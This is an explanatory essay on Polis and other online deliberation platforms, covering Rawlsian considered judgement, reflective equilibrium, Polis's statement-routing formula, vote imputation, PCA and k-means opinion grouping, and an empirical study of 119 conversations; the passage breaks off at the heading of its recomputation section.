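# Computational Deliberation Tools for Aggregating Public Moral Judgement

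## What the tools do and what counts as considered judgement

Computational deliberation tools are websites where large numbers of people submit short statements, vote on each other's and receive a statistical summary of the votes. Governments, political movements, journalists and researchers use them to learn what a population thinks about a contested question. The question is often partly moral, such as who should carry a risk or what a new rule should forbid. One of the best known is Polis, an open-source platform from 2012.

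*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) illustrates a short visit to Polis with a toy conversation about whether cats or dogs make the better pet. A participant follows a link and sees a card with one statement, such as "Dogs are more social than cats!", above buttons for agree, disagree and pass. A counter shows how many statements remain. The participant presses a button and the next card appears. Some of the early cards state facts instead of opinions ("I currently own a cat"), so that the convener, the person or body running the conversation, can later see what sort of people hold which views. Below the card is a box for a new statement of up to 140 characters. A note beside it warns that the statement has to stand alone, because it will not be a reply to anyone.

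Gelauff collected the vote records of 119 real Polis conversations and measured how people use this screen. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of 239 seconds. Dividing these medians gives a rough figure of eight or nine seconds per statement. A quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer, and a tenth cast 136 or more. About 16% wrote a statement of their own. About 8.5% were recorded returning for a second session, but Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so it counts anyone who returns on another device as a new participant.

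The participant may also see a map. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the fullest version in *Polis*, where each participant has a position in an "opinion landscape" and outlines mark the opinion groups, clusters of people who voted alike. Clicking on a group brings up the statements that set it apart. Conveners can replace the map with a simple list or switch it off. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, suggests in *Configuration Scenarios* leaving the map on for data-literate participants who would enjoy watching their own position move, and turning it off where live results might sway the voting. When Small and colleagues wrote, nobody had studied whether live results do sway the voting.

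### From wiki surveys to Polis

Survey researchers have long had to choose between closed questions, whose answers are easy to count, and open questions, which can turn up answers the researcher never thought of. In one experiment, researchers asked people what they value in a job. Virtually everyone picked one of five answers when the question listed them, but nearly 60% gave an answer outside those five when it had no list.

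Salganik and Levy (2015), in *Wiki Surveys*, recount that experiment and propose a hybrid in which respondents write part of the survey, much as readers write Wikipedia. They want the survey to be "greedy", taking as much or as little as each person offers; "collaborative", letting respondents vote on ideas that earlier respondents added; and "adaptive", using earlier answers to choose what to show next. They argue for greediness using Wikipedia's records, where a rule that every editor make exactly ten edits would exclude about 95% of the edits people contribute.

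On the website All Our Ideas, respondents see two ideas at a time and pick the better one. In October 2010, the New York City Mayor's Office began using it to ask how to make the city greener, starting with 25 ideas of its own. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and added 464 ideas. All Our Ideas gives each idea a score from 0 to 100, which is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen rival.

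Polis fits the same definition, and Small and colleagues, who include its makers, call it a wiki survey. Choosing between two ideas forces people to set priorities, but Polis shows statements one at a time, so participants can agree with all of them. Small and colleagues concede that Polis is poor at ranking options. Polis instead shows who agrees with whom. To do this, its makers borrowed from the class of methods that OkCupid and Netflix use to match people with partners and films.

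Taiwan has used Polis in lawmaking. Because the code is open, anyone can run a copy or build a variant, as developers in Finland, Brazil, the Netherlands and elsewhere have done. This also means that no public list of conversations exists, so Gelauff searched the web for them and found usable data for 271. Among the 119 he analysed closely, the median conversation had 332 participants and the largest had more than 33,000.

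### The loop

For all their differences in detail, these platforms share a basic design. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes it as a loop with three parts:

1. Ideas elicitation: participants contribute pieces of text, usually on top of an initial set from the convener.
2. Attitudes elicitation: participants evaluate those texts, by approving or disapproving (Polis), by ranking (All Our Ideas) or by some other scale.
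3. Sense-making: software analyses the evaluations and presents the state of the discussion back to the participants.

The summary then prompts new ideas, and the loop starts again. Grossi compares the algorithms behind this loop to the rules of order in a parliament, because they determine who says what and when. On this account, the third part is essential because each participant sees only a small sample of what others have written and, without a summary, would have no view of the whole.

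The conversation as a whole may go through the loop many times, but Gelauff's figures suggest that the typical participant goes through it once. If fewer than one participant in ten returns, most people vote, perhaps look at the map, and leave before anyone has had time to react to what they contributed. Small and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: people who arrive early never see later statements unless they come back.

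### Poll, aggregation or deliberation

Small and colleagues describe Polis as a way to scale deliberation. Grossi also uses the word "deliberation", while granting that the process necessarily differs from face-to-face discussion. Whether the word fits depends on whether participants can change the questions and whether they exchange reasons.

In an ordinary opinion poll, a researcher writes the questions and respondents answer them separately, so they can neither change the questions nor respond to one another's arguments. In a deliberation such as a citizens' jury, participants can do both. A juror can object that the question is badly put, hear an argument, answer it, and change their mind in front of the person who made it. Polis participants can change the questions, because each statement they add, if the convener approves it, becomes a question for everyone who comes later.

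Whether participants exchange reasons is harder to judge. They do meet reasons and vote on them, since "Cats require less care", another statement from Gelauff's toy conversation, is a reason for preferring cats. But someone who thinks it a bad reason can only press disagree, so whoever wrote it never learns why they disagree and has no occasion to defend the claim or drop it. The makers left out replies on purpose. Small and colleagues argue that threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic, and The Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ* adds that without direct replies there is no way to troll. These are real benefits, but leaving out replies also removes the back-and-forth that makes a discussion deliberative.

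"Aggregation platform" is therefore the more accurate name. *Digital Engagement Design Variables* (Haas Lyons, 2020) sorts online engagement by whether it produces individual opinions, group preferences or group agreements. Polis produces something like group preferences, but not group agreements, because participants vote separately and don't agree anything with one another.

Deliberation can still happen elsewhere in the process. Tom Atlee, in an account on The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis* page, describes the tool as an interactive "suggestion box" and says organisers usually hand the results to a dialogue among stakeholders, citizens or decision-makers. The votes are then input to that dialogue, and any considered judgement comes from its participants.

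### Considered judgement

"Considered" has a fairly exact meaning in moral philosophy, which it owes to the American philosopher John Rawls. He wanted to test moral principles against the judgements people actually make, but only against those that people make under good conditions. Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, gives a strict list:

- The judge must be safe from any foreseeable consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain from it.
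- The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind.
- Before the verdict there must be a careful inquiry into the facts, and everyone concerned must have a fair chance to state their side.
- The judge must feel certain.
- Competent judges at other times and places must have decided similar cases the same way.
- The verdict must not come from consciously applying an ethical principle. Otherwise it would be circular to use the verdict to test that principle.

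Rawls's later and better-known definition, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is looser. *Reflective Equilibrium*, Carl Knight's current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarises it as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly. The person is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose. The definition no longer requires agreement with other judges. Knight notes that someone can meet all three conditions and still be badly and confidently wrong.

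MIT Technology Review gives a sample Polis statement, "Uber drivers should need the same licenses cab drivers do." A cab driver who votes to agree stands to gain, so by Rawls's standard the vote is not a considered judgement. Yet a convener consulting on taxi rules has every reason to invite cab drivers, because the rules will govern their working lives. The ideal of democratic consultation, which includes people with a stake, therefore conflicts with the ideal of considered judgement, which excludes the judgements of people who stand to gain. Polis meets Rawls's standard better in other respects. Anonymity protects voters from punishment, and open submission lets all sides state their case, at least to voters who happen to see it. But eight or nine seconds leave voters little time to inquire into the facts.

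Some philosophers would accept the votes anyway. Knight cites David Lewis, who held that intuitions and philosophical theories are both simply opinions, and that the task is to bring them into balance. On Lewis's view, a hasty vote is acceptable as a *starting point*. The next step is then what matters, and that is the second half of Rawls's method.

### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches when their considered judgements and moral principles fit together, after revising each in the light of the other. The philosopher Norman Daniels gives an example in the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Many people start out thinking that rationing medical treatment by age is as wrong as rationing it by race. Suppose one of them tries to state the principle behind this judgement, and settles on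 the idea that a rule is unjust if it creates inequalities between persons. Rationing by race does this, since nobody changes race. But everyone ages, so a rule that gives people more treatment when young and less when old treats everybody alike if it applies over the whole lifespan. The principle therefore doesn't rule out age rationing, and the person has to revise either the principle or the judgement. In Daniels's example they revise the judgement, and come to think that age rationing might be acceptable under some conditions, while race rationing never would be.

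People can also revise a principle to fit an intuition. The University of Hong Kong's *Reflective equilibrium* tutorial gives the example of "never kill the innocent", which conflicts with an intuition and is revised to allow an exception when killing is the only way to save a much larger number of innocent people.

In the age example, a Polis participant might see the statement "Hospitals should never ration treatment by age" and, twenty cards later, "A rule is unjust only if it leaves some people worse off than others over a whole life." The participant can agree with both without noticing the tension, and the software will not detect it either. Small and colleagues explain that Polis assumes no relationship between statements and that its algorithms use only the votes, not the text. Any revision happens in the participant's head and is recorded only if a later vote happens to reflect it.

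The person in Daniels's example has reached a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, in which their judgements about cases fit their principles. A utilitarian, a Kantian and a libertarian can each reach one and still disagree. Daniels therefore suggests that the narrow version may be better suited to moral anthropology, which describes what people believe, than to showing what they ought to believe. An opinion map has the same limit, because it would not show which group was right even if every group on it held fully coherent views.

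*Wide* reflective equilibrium is meant to do more. A Harvard University course handout sets out Daniels's definition as coherence among three sets of beliefs that one person holds:

(a) considered moral judgements,
(b) moral principles,
(c) relevant background theories.

The narrow version has only (a) and (b). Adding (c) means testing one's principles against rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and scientific findings about people and societies. Daniels also wants the background theories to have some support of their own, because they add nothing if they rest on the same judgements as the principles.

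In the age case, going wide would mean asking how a utilitarian would distribute the treatment, how much good it does at different ages, and how the rule would affect people who are already old when it begins. They would get less now without having had the extra share when they were young, so the argument about whole lifespans would not cover them. A consideration like that could well reopen the question.

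Reflective equilibrium is impossible to carry out in full, as Knight says, and Rawls compared his own theory with only a few familiar rivals. Even a specialist can fall short. In *Turning the trolley with reflective equilibrium*, Rechnitzer (2022) reconstructs a well-known paper in which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argues that a bystander must not divert a runaway trolley from five workmen onto one. Rechnitzer finds that one of Thomson's adjustments holds up, but that her final position does not reach a justified equilibrium. It is therefore fairer to judge a tool by whether it moves people any distance towards equilibrium than by whether they reach it.

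Some philosophers reject the standard itself. Richard Brandt objected that strong initial belief is no evidence of truth, so the method might produce only a coherent fiction. Reflection may also fail to correct biases in the initial judgements. Knight cites a 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Defenders usually reply that wide reflective equilibrium can accommodate such findings, since a person who learns about order effects can allow for them. That seems right, but it helps only people who get the chance to learn about the bias and think again.

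Reflective equilibrium is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and it defines "considered" in a way that one can check. It describes how one person reasons, so it doesn't apply directly to a public, though philosophers have proposed collective versions. Daniels warns against treating consensus as a substitute, because people can say they agree without their beliefs being coherent. Polis is good at finding statements that people agree on, but this leaves open when a summary of many such votes counts as a public's considered moral judgement.

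## How statements and votes are collected

Polis collects its data in four steps: seeding, submission, moderation and routing. The convener writes the seed statements, participants submit more, and the convener decides which of those to admit. Software then picks the statement each participant sees next, using a rule written by Polis's developers. Participants are free to vote as they like, but they have little say over which statements they see.

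### The evidence from 119 conversations

When a Polis convener publishes a report, anyone with its address can download the anonymous votes behind it. For his August 2026 study, Gelauff found 329 folders of such data through a web search. He removed 56 duplicates, two demonstrations and one nearly empty conversation, and added one that its convener had published as a spreadsheet. This left 271 conversations with about 8.6 million votes. He then dropped 94 with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear period of voting, two whose votes he did not trust and six more that he quarantined. The remaining 119 hold about 6.9 million votes.

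Gelauff included the Polis conversations he could find, so they are not a representative sample of all Polis conversations. A single Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of those he found. He thinks the range of behaviour in the data is more informative than the exact percentages.

The study also cannot establish causes. Nobody assigned conveners at random to moderate strictly or loosely, so if strictly moderated conversations turn out differently, the reason could be the topic or the people invited. The files contain a conversation's final settings but not any earlier ones. They also don't record when a moderator approved a statement, so Gelauff had to infer the time from the first vote by someone other than the statement's author.

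### Seeding

Seed statements give the first participants something to vote on and set the tone. An older Polis help page, *Seed Comments*, recommends writing seeds on both sides of the issue and offers conveners a form for adding them without voting on them. Some conveners take seeds from other sources. Civic Tech Toronto's *Methodology* page describes a consultation on electoral reform that took its seeds from reports by members of parliament on their town-hall meetings.

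In Gelauff's collection, the median convener wrote 23 seed statements before voting began, and one wrote 142. Seed statements made up 17.6% of the final statements in the median conversation, and every conversation also included other statements. In 61% of conversations, the convener added more statements later.

Participants agree with seeds less often than with one another's statements. Of the 2,805 opening seeds that drew at least seven votes, 70.1% received a majority of agree votes, compared with 84.2% of participants' statements. Participants disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on seeds and 17.0% of their votes on one another's statements.

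The comparison between conveners' and participants' statements is uneven, so it doesn't establish that participants understand public opinion better. A convener who follows the advice to write on both sides will produce some seeds that most people reject. Participants' statements count here only if a moderator approved them and at least seven other people saw them, and the routing rule helps popular statements reach that number. The figures do suggest that people don't simply agree with whatever the convener writes. Finding out how far the seeds influence what participants go on to write would require running the same topic several times with different seeds.

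### Submission

Any participant can add a statement unless the convener has switched submissions off. When a participant adds one, Polis records an "agree" vote on it for them, and they never get the chance to vote on it themselves.

This assumes that people support what they write. Gelauff tested the assumption by predicting how writers would have voted on their own statements. Suppose that most people who agreed with "Dogs are more loyal" also agreed with a new statement, "Dogs make the better pet". If the writer of the new statement had agreed with the one about loyalty, the method predicts that they agree with their own. Gelauff had enough data to do this for 6,980 statements, and the method predicted that the writer would disagree with their own statement in 18.5% of cases.

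Some of these authors may have been playing devil's advocate or checking how others would react. But the prediction will also be wrong for people with unusual combinations of views, who have more reason than most to write a statement because nobody else will have stated their position. The true share of false "agree" votes is therefore unknown and could be well below 18.5%, although the method did predict that, on average, authors favour their own statement over the next one they voted on. One automatic vote hardly matters to a statement with 79 votes, about the median, but it can matter to one with three or four.

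Statements with so few votes are often the ones that people submitted late. Small and colleagues acknowledge that early statements gather more votes because more people have the chance to see them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* page suggests stopping submissions before voting ends, for instance after one week of a two-week conversation. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) develops methods for representing groups fairly when most people have seen only some of the statements. It also recommends a deadline for submissions, because its methods can guarantee nothing for a statement that too few people voted on. After the deadline, people cannot add statements, even if they have just joined or have a new idea after reading other people's statements.

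### Moderation

Conveners choose between two moderation schemes. Under strict moderation, other participants see a new statement only after the convener accepts it. Under permissive moderation, other participants can see it immediately, and the convener may remove it later. Strict moderation is the default, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* page. Gelauff could determine the scheme for 115 conversations, of which 59 used strict moderation.

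Moderation is useful because participants' attention is limited. In a large conversation, thousands of people may vote on a statement that reads "lol whatever". The Computational Democracy Project advises conveners to reject spam, duplicates and statements that contain more than one idea. One of its examples calls for treating opioids as a health emergency and also for imprisoning doctors who overprescribe them. Someone who accepts only half of this has no suitable way to vote, so the convener should reject the statement and resubmit each half as a separate seed statement.

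Conveners seem to reword some participants' statements. Gelauff found that 9.8% of the statements conveners added mid-conversation closely resembled an earlier participant statement, while only 0.2% resembled a later one. Nobody can edit a statement after it is submitted, so even fixing a typo means rejecting the original and adding a new statement.

Conveners differ over what else to keep out. The Computational Democracy Project's *Extremism* page tells them not to reject opinions just because they seem extreme, since one purpose is to learn how many people hold such opinions. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation* page bars factual claims that moderators can't easily verify, and asks participants to stick to their values and experiences. This probably keeps out some misinformation, but people's moral views often depend on their factual beliefs. Someone who opposes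 a drug policy because they expect it to cause more deaths could state their opposition, but perhaps not their reason for it. That makes it harder for others to be informed enough to reach a considered judgement.

Participants can't check how the convener uses this power while the conversation is running, because Polis doesn't tell them whether their statements were accepted. Small and colleagues admit that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators". In the 112 conversations for which Gelauff breaks the figures down, participants submitted about 37,000 statements and conveners rejected about 45% of them. Fewer than half reached another participant. Conveners reject a much smaller share in the typical conversation, but the conversations with the most submissions raise the overall rate.

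Gelauff looked at 1,212 statements that received at least ten votes before the convener rejected them, and compared each with others in the same conversation that had equally many votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement. Most of that difference came from passes, with no clear increase in disagreement, so people seem to have found these statements unclear or irrelevant more than objectionable. This is mildly reassuring about whether moderators reject statements for being unpopular, but it doesn't show whether conveners block unwelcome views before anyone can vote on them.

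Leaving every statement in can also discourage participation. In slides on Polis, Simon Wright warns that the number of similar, off-topic or nonsensical statements can put people off.

### Routing

Until January 2018, Polis picked the next card at random and gave every statement the same chance. Since then its intended method has been a weighted draw. The weight of a statement is its priority:

**priority = [(1 − p) · (1 + E) · a · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²**

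Here S is the number of votes on the statement so far, including passes. The chance that a participant sees a given statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements that the participant hasn't voted on yet. The factors work as follows:

- **a** is the smoothed agree rate, (A + 1)/(S + 2), where A is the number of agree votes. The added 1 and 2 make a new statement start at one half and stop the rate from ever reaching zero. The developers included this factor to help build consensus.
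- **1 − p** shrinks as people pass. The smoothed pass rate p is (P + 1)/(S + 2), where P is the number of passes. Frequent passes suggest that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, although the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* page mentions a debate over whether people also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language.
- **1 + E** favours statements that divide people. E, the extremity, is the distance on the opinion map between the centre and an imaginary participant who has agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. Votes on statements with a high E help to place a participant on the map.
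- **1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5)** is a bonus for new statements. It is 9 before anyone has voted, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten and 1.5 after twenty, and it approaches 1 from there.

Squaring the product exaggerates every difference. Statements of fact about the participant, such as "I currently own a cat", have a fixed priority of 49 instead of one calculated with the formula.

For example, a new statement with E = 0 starts with agree and pass rates of one half, so its priority is (½ × 1 × ½ × 9)², or about 5.1. An older statement with ten agree votes, ten disagree votes and the same E has a priority of (21/22 × 1 × ½ × 1.5)², or about 0.5. The new statement is therefore about ten times as likely to come up next.

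Early passes lower a statement's priority the most, because a pass raises p and also lowers a. If the first three voters all disagree with a statement, it has 1/16 of the priority it would have had if they had all agreed, and if all three pass, it has 1/256. Gelauff notes that a statement with such a start may rarely come up again for a long time.

### What routing does to unpopular moral views

The formula gives higher priority to statements that people agree with. Suppose two statements have the same E and ten votes each, with no passes. If everyone agreed with the first and disagreed with the second, their agree rates are 11/12 and 1/12. All the other factors are equal, so the first statement's priority is (11/12 ÷ 1/12)² = 121 times the second's. With thirty votes each, it is 961 times the second's.

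Voters are rarely unanimous. If one in ten thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food, and nobody passes, the statement "Killing animals for food is wrong" would get one agree vote out of ten, while "There is nothing wrong with killing animals for food" would get nine. Votes on either statement give the same information about the voters and divide them in the same way, so E should be about equal for both. Yet the second statement has 25 times the priority of the first, since (10/12 ÷ 2/12)² = 25.

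This need not distort the opinion map much, because people in the minority can still press "disagree" when they see the majority's statements. But most participants will see their own majority view stated and agree with it, and few will see the minority view put by someone who holds it. Wide reflective equilibrium requires people to test their principles against rival ones, and this rule makes them less likely to encounter any. An unpopular statement also gathers votes slowly, so if its first ten voters happen to be unusually hostile, its votes may understate its support for a long time.

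In the rule's defence, no priority ever reaches zero, and the Computational Democracy Project stresses on its *Semi Randomly* page that any admitted statement can still appear to any participant at any time. E also gives some help to a view with a solid minority behind it, because E rises when a statement separates one group from the rest, but it gives much less to a view whose few supporters are scattered across all the groups.

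The obvious alternatives also have faults. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (Janssens and Van De Putte, 2026) examines platforms that show proposals in a long list. Sorting by date rewards people for timing their posts. Sorting by number of approvals lets one large, like-minded group push everyone else's proposals down the list. A random order avoids both problems, but it fills the top of the list with proposals that hardly anyone supports, and users can no longer move a good one up. Polis partly avoids the problem with approvals because it uses the *rate* of agreement, so a statement gains nothing just from being shown more often. But Janssens and Van De Putte also argue that, during deliberation, giving every participant some hearing matters more than giving proposals attention in proportion to their support. By that standard, multiplying by the agree rate and then squaring the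 result is hard to justify.

Gelauff reports that a bug disabled the rule in Polis from March 2025 to July 2026, giving every statement the same chance of being shown. Development notes from the Polis project in 2026 describe what appears to be the same fault. The new version of the statistical software did not calculate priorities, so the server chose statements uniformly at random. Participants could hardly have noticed, because they see one statement at a time.

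The bug may help test whether the rule explains why participants' statements win more agreement than seeds. If it does, the gap should be smaller in conversations from those sixteen months or so. Gelauff suggests this comparison but has not made it, and it would require knowing which conversations ran on the faulty version. The rule may also change again. Colin Megill, one of Polis's makers, wrote in 2025 that about a third of the cards might one day come from topics personalised to the participant, with the rest split between statements of general importance and the existing weighted draw.

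### Exhaustible and open-ended conversations

How much routing matters depends on how many of the statements people vote on. Gelauff classifies 48 conversations as exhaustible and 64 as open-ended. The median participant voted on 93% of the statements available to them in the exhaustible conversations and 15% in the open-ended ones. The median exhaustible conversation had 85 statements, and the median open-ended one had 208.

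Gelauff sorted the conversations by the share of statements that participants completed, so the gap between 93% and 15% is not in itself a finding about how people behave. But people with fewer statements to vote on cast slightly more votes in their first session, a median of 33 against 27, in about the same time. Gelauff hypothesizes that people who can see the end try to reach it, which is plausible because the screen counts down the remaining statements. However, exhaustible conversations also had fewer than half as many participants, and a small group that a convener invited personally might be keener to begin with. Across all the conversations, those with 10% more statements also had about 2% more votes per participant, which is some evidence against this hypothesis.

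A convener can create an exhaustible conversation without intending to. If most people arrive before the convener has approved any new statements, they run out of statements to vote on and leave, and the statements they submitted reach only the few who come later. Heavy rejection doesn't seem to be the usual cause, since conveners rejected 14% of submissions in the median exhaustible conversation and 30% in the median open-ended one.

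Routing determines which statements a person votes on in an open-ended conversation, but mostly affects their order in an exhaustible one, where nearly everyone sees nearly all of them. Someone who votes on 15% of 208 statements votes on about 31. If statements were drawn uniformly at random, two such people would have only about five in common, and Polis would have to estimate from such sparse records whether they think alike.

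## How votes become opinion groups

Polis recomputes its opinion groups as new votes come in. Facilitators, journalists and researchers often begin their accounts of a conversation with the number of groups it produced. Small and colleagues describe how Polis forms these groups, and the steps are easiest to follow in an example small enough to check by hand.

### The vote matrix

Suppose seven people vote on five statements about eating meat:

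1. "Killing animals for food is wrong."
2. "Factory farms should be illegal."
3. "What people eat is nobody else's business."
4. "Hunting is kinder than farming."
5. "Causing animals needless pain is wrong."

Polis builds a vote matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0. A dash marks a statement that the person didn't vote on.

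| | 1. Killing | 2. Factory farms | 3. Nobody's business | 4. Hunting | 5. Needless pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | +1 | – | +1 | +1 |
| Ben | +1 | – | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cleo | – | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Dan | −1 | −1 | – | +1 | +1 |
| Eve | −1 | – | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Finn | – | −1 | +1 | −1 | – |
| Gus | – | – | – | – | +1 |

Ana, Ben and Cleo object to meat, while Dan, Eve and Finn defend it. Votes on hunting split along the same lines, and everyone who voted on needless pain agreed that it is wrong.

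Real matrices are much emptier than this one, especially in open-ended conversations, where most people vote on only a small share of the statements. Algorithms can still find patterns, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* page says, but the result depends on the values the software fills in for the missing votes.

### Filling the empty cells

The next steps need a number in every cell, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. Two people agreed with statement 1 and two disagreed, so Cleo and Finn each get a 0, the same as a pass. Everyone who voted on statement 5 agreed, so Finn gets +1, the same as an agree vote. If eight people had agreed with a statement and two had disagreed, everyone who hadn't voted on it would get 0.6.

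Statisticians call this imputation. Grossi objects on democratic grounds that it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. Finn, for example, was never asked whether causing animals needless pain is wrong, and he may not think it is.

The made-up votes have a limited effect. The next step subtracts each column's average from every cell, so a filled cell becomes 0 and doesn't push the person in either direction. The agreement rates that Polis reports for each statement also count only real votes. But filling does make people look more moderate than they probably are. Cleo's votes on meat resemble those of Ana and Ben, who both think killing animals for food is wrong, yet the matrix treats her as neutral on it. Grossi mentions that Remesh, another platform, predicts missing attitudes with more sophisticated methods. A good prediction would probably place Cleo more accurately,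 but it would also attribute a more definite opinion to her, so the democratic objection would remain.

People with very few votes land near the centre of the map, so Polis leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. Small and colleagues call the number "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it from experience. According to Gelauff, the software also keeps anyone who had at some point voted on every statement then available, and makes an exception for very small conversations. The example would need a lower threshold, say three votes, which would exclude Gus.

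Because of this step, the quarter of Gelauff's participants who cast six votes or fewer in their first session don't belong to any opinion group, unless they came back or had run out of statements to vote on.

### From five dimensions to two

With five statements, each participant is a point in a space with five dimensions. Nobody can draw that, so Polis uses principal component analysis, or PCA, to find the flat plane that fits the points best. If xᵢ is participant i's point and x̂ᵢ is the nearest point on the plane, PCA chooses the plane that minimises the sum of the squared distances between them:

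**Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²**

The plane's first axis is the direction along which participants differ most. The second is the direction, among those at right angles to the first, along which they differ most.

In the example, the first axis is the dispute about meat. A participant's position on it is their vote on statement 1, plus their vote on statement 2, minus their vote on statement 3, all divided by √3. Ana, Ben and Cleo are at +1.15, and Dan, Eve and Finn are at −1.15. The second axis is the vote on hunting. Together the two axes keep 75% of the variation in the votes. Two axes would usually keep less in a conversation with 200 statements.

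Statement 5 does not affect the map because everyone who voted on it gave the same answer. The map shows only differences between participants, so a moral judgement they all share does not appear on it. This is one reason not to read the map as a summary of what a public believes.

Polis finds the axes by power iteration. The software guesses a direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the vote data, which turns it towards the direction along which votes differ most. When new votes arrive, the software starts from the old axes, so it needs only a few more rounds.

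Grossi points out that PCA was not designed for data like approvals and disapprovals. PCA treats votes as measurements on a scale, with a pass exactly halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. Someone who passes because a statement is badly worded therefore gets the same number as someone who is torn.

### Moving people back out

Filling empty cells pulls people with few votes towards the centre. To correct for this, Polis multiplies both of a participant's coordinates by

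**√(C / Cp)**

where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number that the participant voted on, including passes. Someone who voted on all 100 statements stays where they are. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 moves out by a factor of √4 = 2, and someone who voted on 31 of 208 moves out by about 2.6.

Small and colleagues first tried C/Cp without the square root and found that it placed too much weight on a person's first few votes. They acknowledge that the current version may still do so. Routing tends to show people the most divisive statements early, so a person's first 25 votes usually reveal more about their position than 25 votes on random statements would.

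The example shows a similar problem. Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve each voted on four of the five statements, so the correction multiplies their distance from the centre by 1.12. Finn voted on three, so it multiplies his by 1.29. He and Cleo were equally far from the centre before the correction. Now he is further out and looks more extreme, only because he never saw a statement that everyone else agreed with.

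In 2021, the makers also reported a bug that counted rejected statements as ones the participant had voted on. The bug weakened the correction most in heavily moderated conversations. Suppose a convener rejects 45 of 100 statements and someone votes on 14 of the other 55. The factor should be √(55/14), or about 2, but counting the 45 rejected statements as votes makes it √(100/59), or about 1.3.

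### Sorting the points into groups

Polis groups the points with a method called k-means. For a given number of groups, K, it looks for the division that minimises

**Σₖ Σₓ ‖x − μₖ‖²**

where the inner sum runs over the members x of group k, and μₖ is the group's centre, the average position of its members. In words, it tries to keep people close to the centre of their own group. The software starts with K provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

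In the example, dividing people by their views on meat gives a total of 5.4. Putting Ana and Dan in one group and everyone else in the other gives 12.0, so the division over meat is better.

Polis runs k-means twice. The first run sorts participants into up to 100 small clusters, mainly to reduce the data the software must send whenever the map changes. The second run combines these clusters into opinion groups. Polis tries every K from 2 to 5 and compares the results by their silhouette score. A course page from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, gives the formula for one point:

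**s = (b − a) / max(a, b)**

Here a is the point's average distance to the other points in its own group, and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the point clearly belongs in its group, and a score near 0 means it is on the border between two groups. Ben's average distance is 1.1 to Ana and Cleo and 2.8 to the other group, so his score is about 0.6. Polis chooses the K with the highest average score.

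Gelauff reports that the software allows at most 2 + n/12 opinion groups, rounded down, up to a maximum of five, so small conversations can have fewer groups. If n is the number of small clusters, six people can form only two groups.

Early in a conversation, a few new votes can change which K scores highest. To keep the number of groups on the screen stable, Polis switches to a new K only after it has scored highest four times in a row.

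### There are always at least two groups

The method can never select a single group because K starts at 2. Starting K at 1 wouldn't change this, because the silhouette score requires b, a distance to another group, which is undefined when there is only one group.

Suppose everyone in the conversation were like Ana, Ben or Cleo, who agree about meat and disagree only about hunting. Polis would still split them into two groups over that disagreement. A reader who saw only "two opinion groups" couldn't tell this conversation from one in which half the participants think the other half are doing something seriously wrong.

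Nor is this a peculiarity of k-means. The EPFL page runs four clustering methods on data with no structure, and all four return clusters.

Gelauff had Polis's reported group counts for 114 conversations, 85 of which had two groups. Two is the fewest groups the method can select, so this is weak evidence that these publics were polarised. Some may have had two real camps, while others had a single spread of opinion that the software divided in two. Distinguishing these cases requires checking how far apart the groups are and which statements they disagree on.

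### The same votes can produce different groups

K-means can stop at a division that isn't the best one, and the result depends on the provisional centres. To see this in the example, suppose participants submit two rewordings of the statement about hunting, and everyone votes on them as they did on the original. Nobody has changed their mind, but the matrix now has three columns about hunting, so hunting becomes the main axis of the map.

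The groups now depend on how the software starts:

| Starting point | Resulting groups | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|
| The centres of the old groups | Ana, Ben, Cleo / Dan, Eve, Finn | 14.7 |
| The first two people on the list | Ana, Dan / Ben, Cleo, Eve, Finn | 13.5 |
| Any start that reaches the best division | Cleo, Finn / Ana, Ben, Dan, Eve | 13.2 |

Polis starts from the old centres, so it would keep the division over meat, even though that division now has the worst total of the three. Many people would still find it the most informative. The best division by the formula reflects three copies of one question, so it puts people who think killing animals is wrong together with people who don't. This is also a reason for conveners to reject duplicates. In Gelauff's initial simulations, the outcome could change quite a bit when the analysis accounted for which statements derive from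 which.

A Polis developer met the same problem with real votes while rewriting the statistical software in another programming language. As jucor explains in *Fix K-means k divergence* (2026), the old version divided the participants in one conversation into two groups, of 50 and 17 people, while the new version found four groups. Both versions used the same votes and produced the same map, but each took its provisional centres from the top of its list of participants. The old version ordered participants by when they first voted, and the new one ordered them by identification number.

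The developer considered the four-group result wrong because the new software was meant to match the old, and changed the order of the list to fix it. But four groups had a silhouette score of 0.508, compared with 0.487 for two, so four was the better result by Polis's own criterion. In another conversation, where 94.5% of the cells were empty, the two versions still disagreed after the fix, and the scores for two and three groups differed by only 0.001.

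### Gelauff's recomputation

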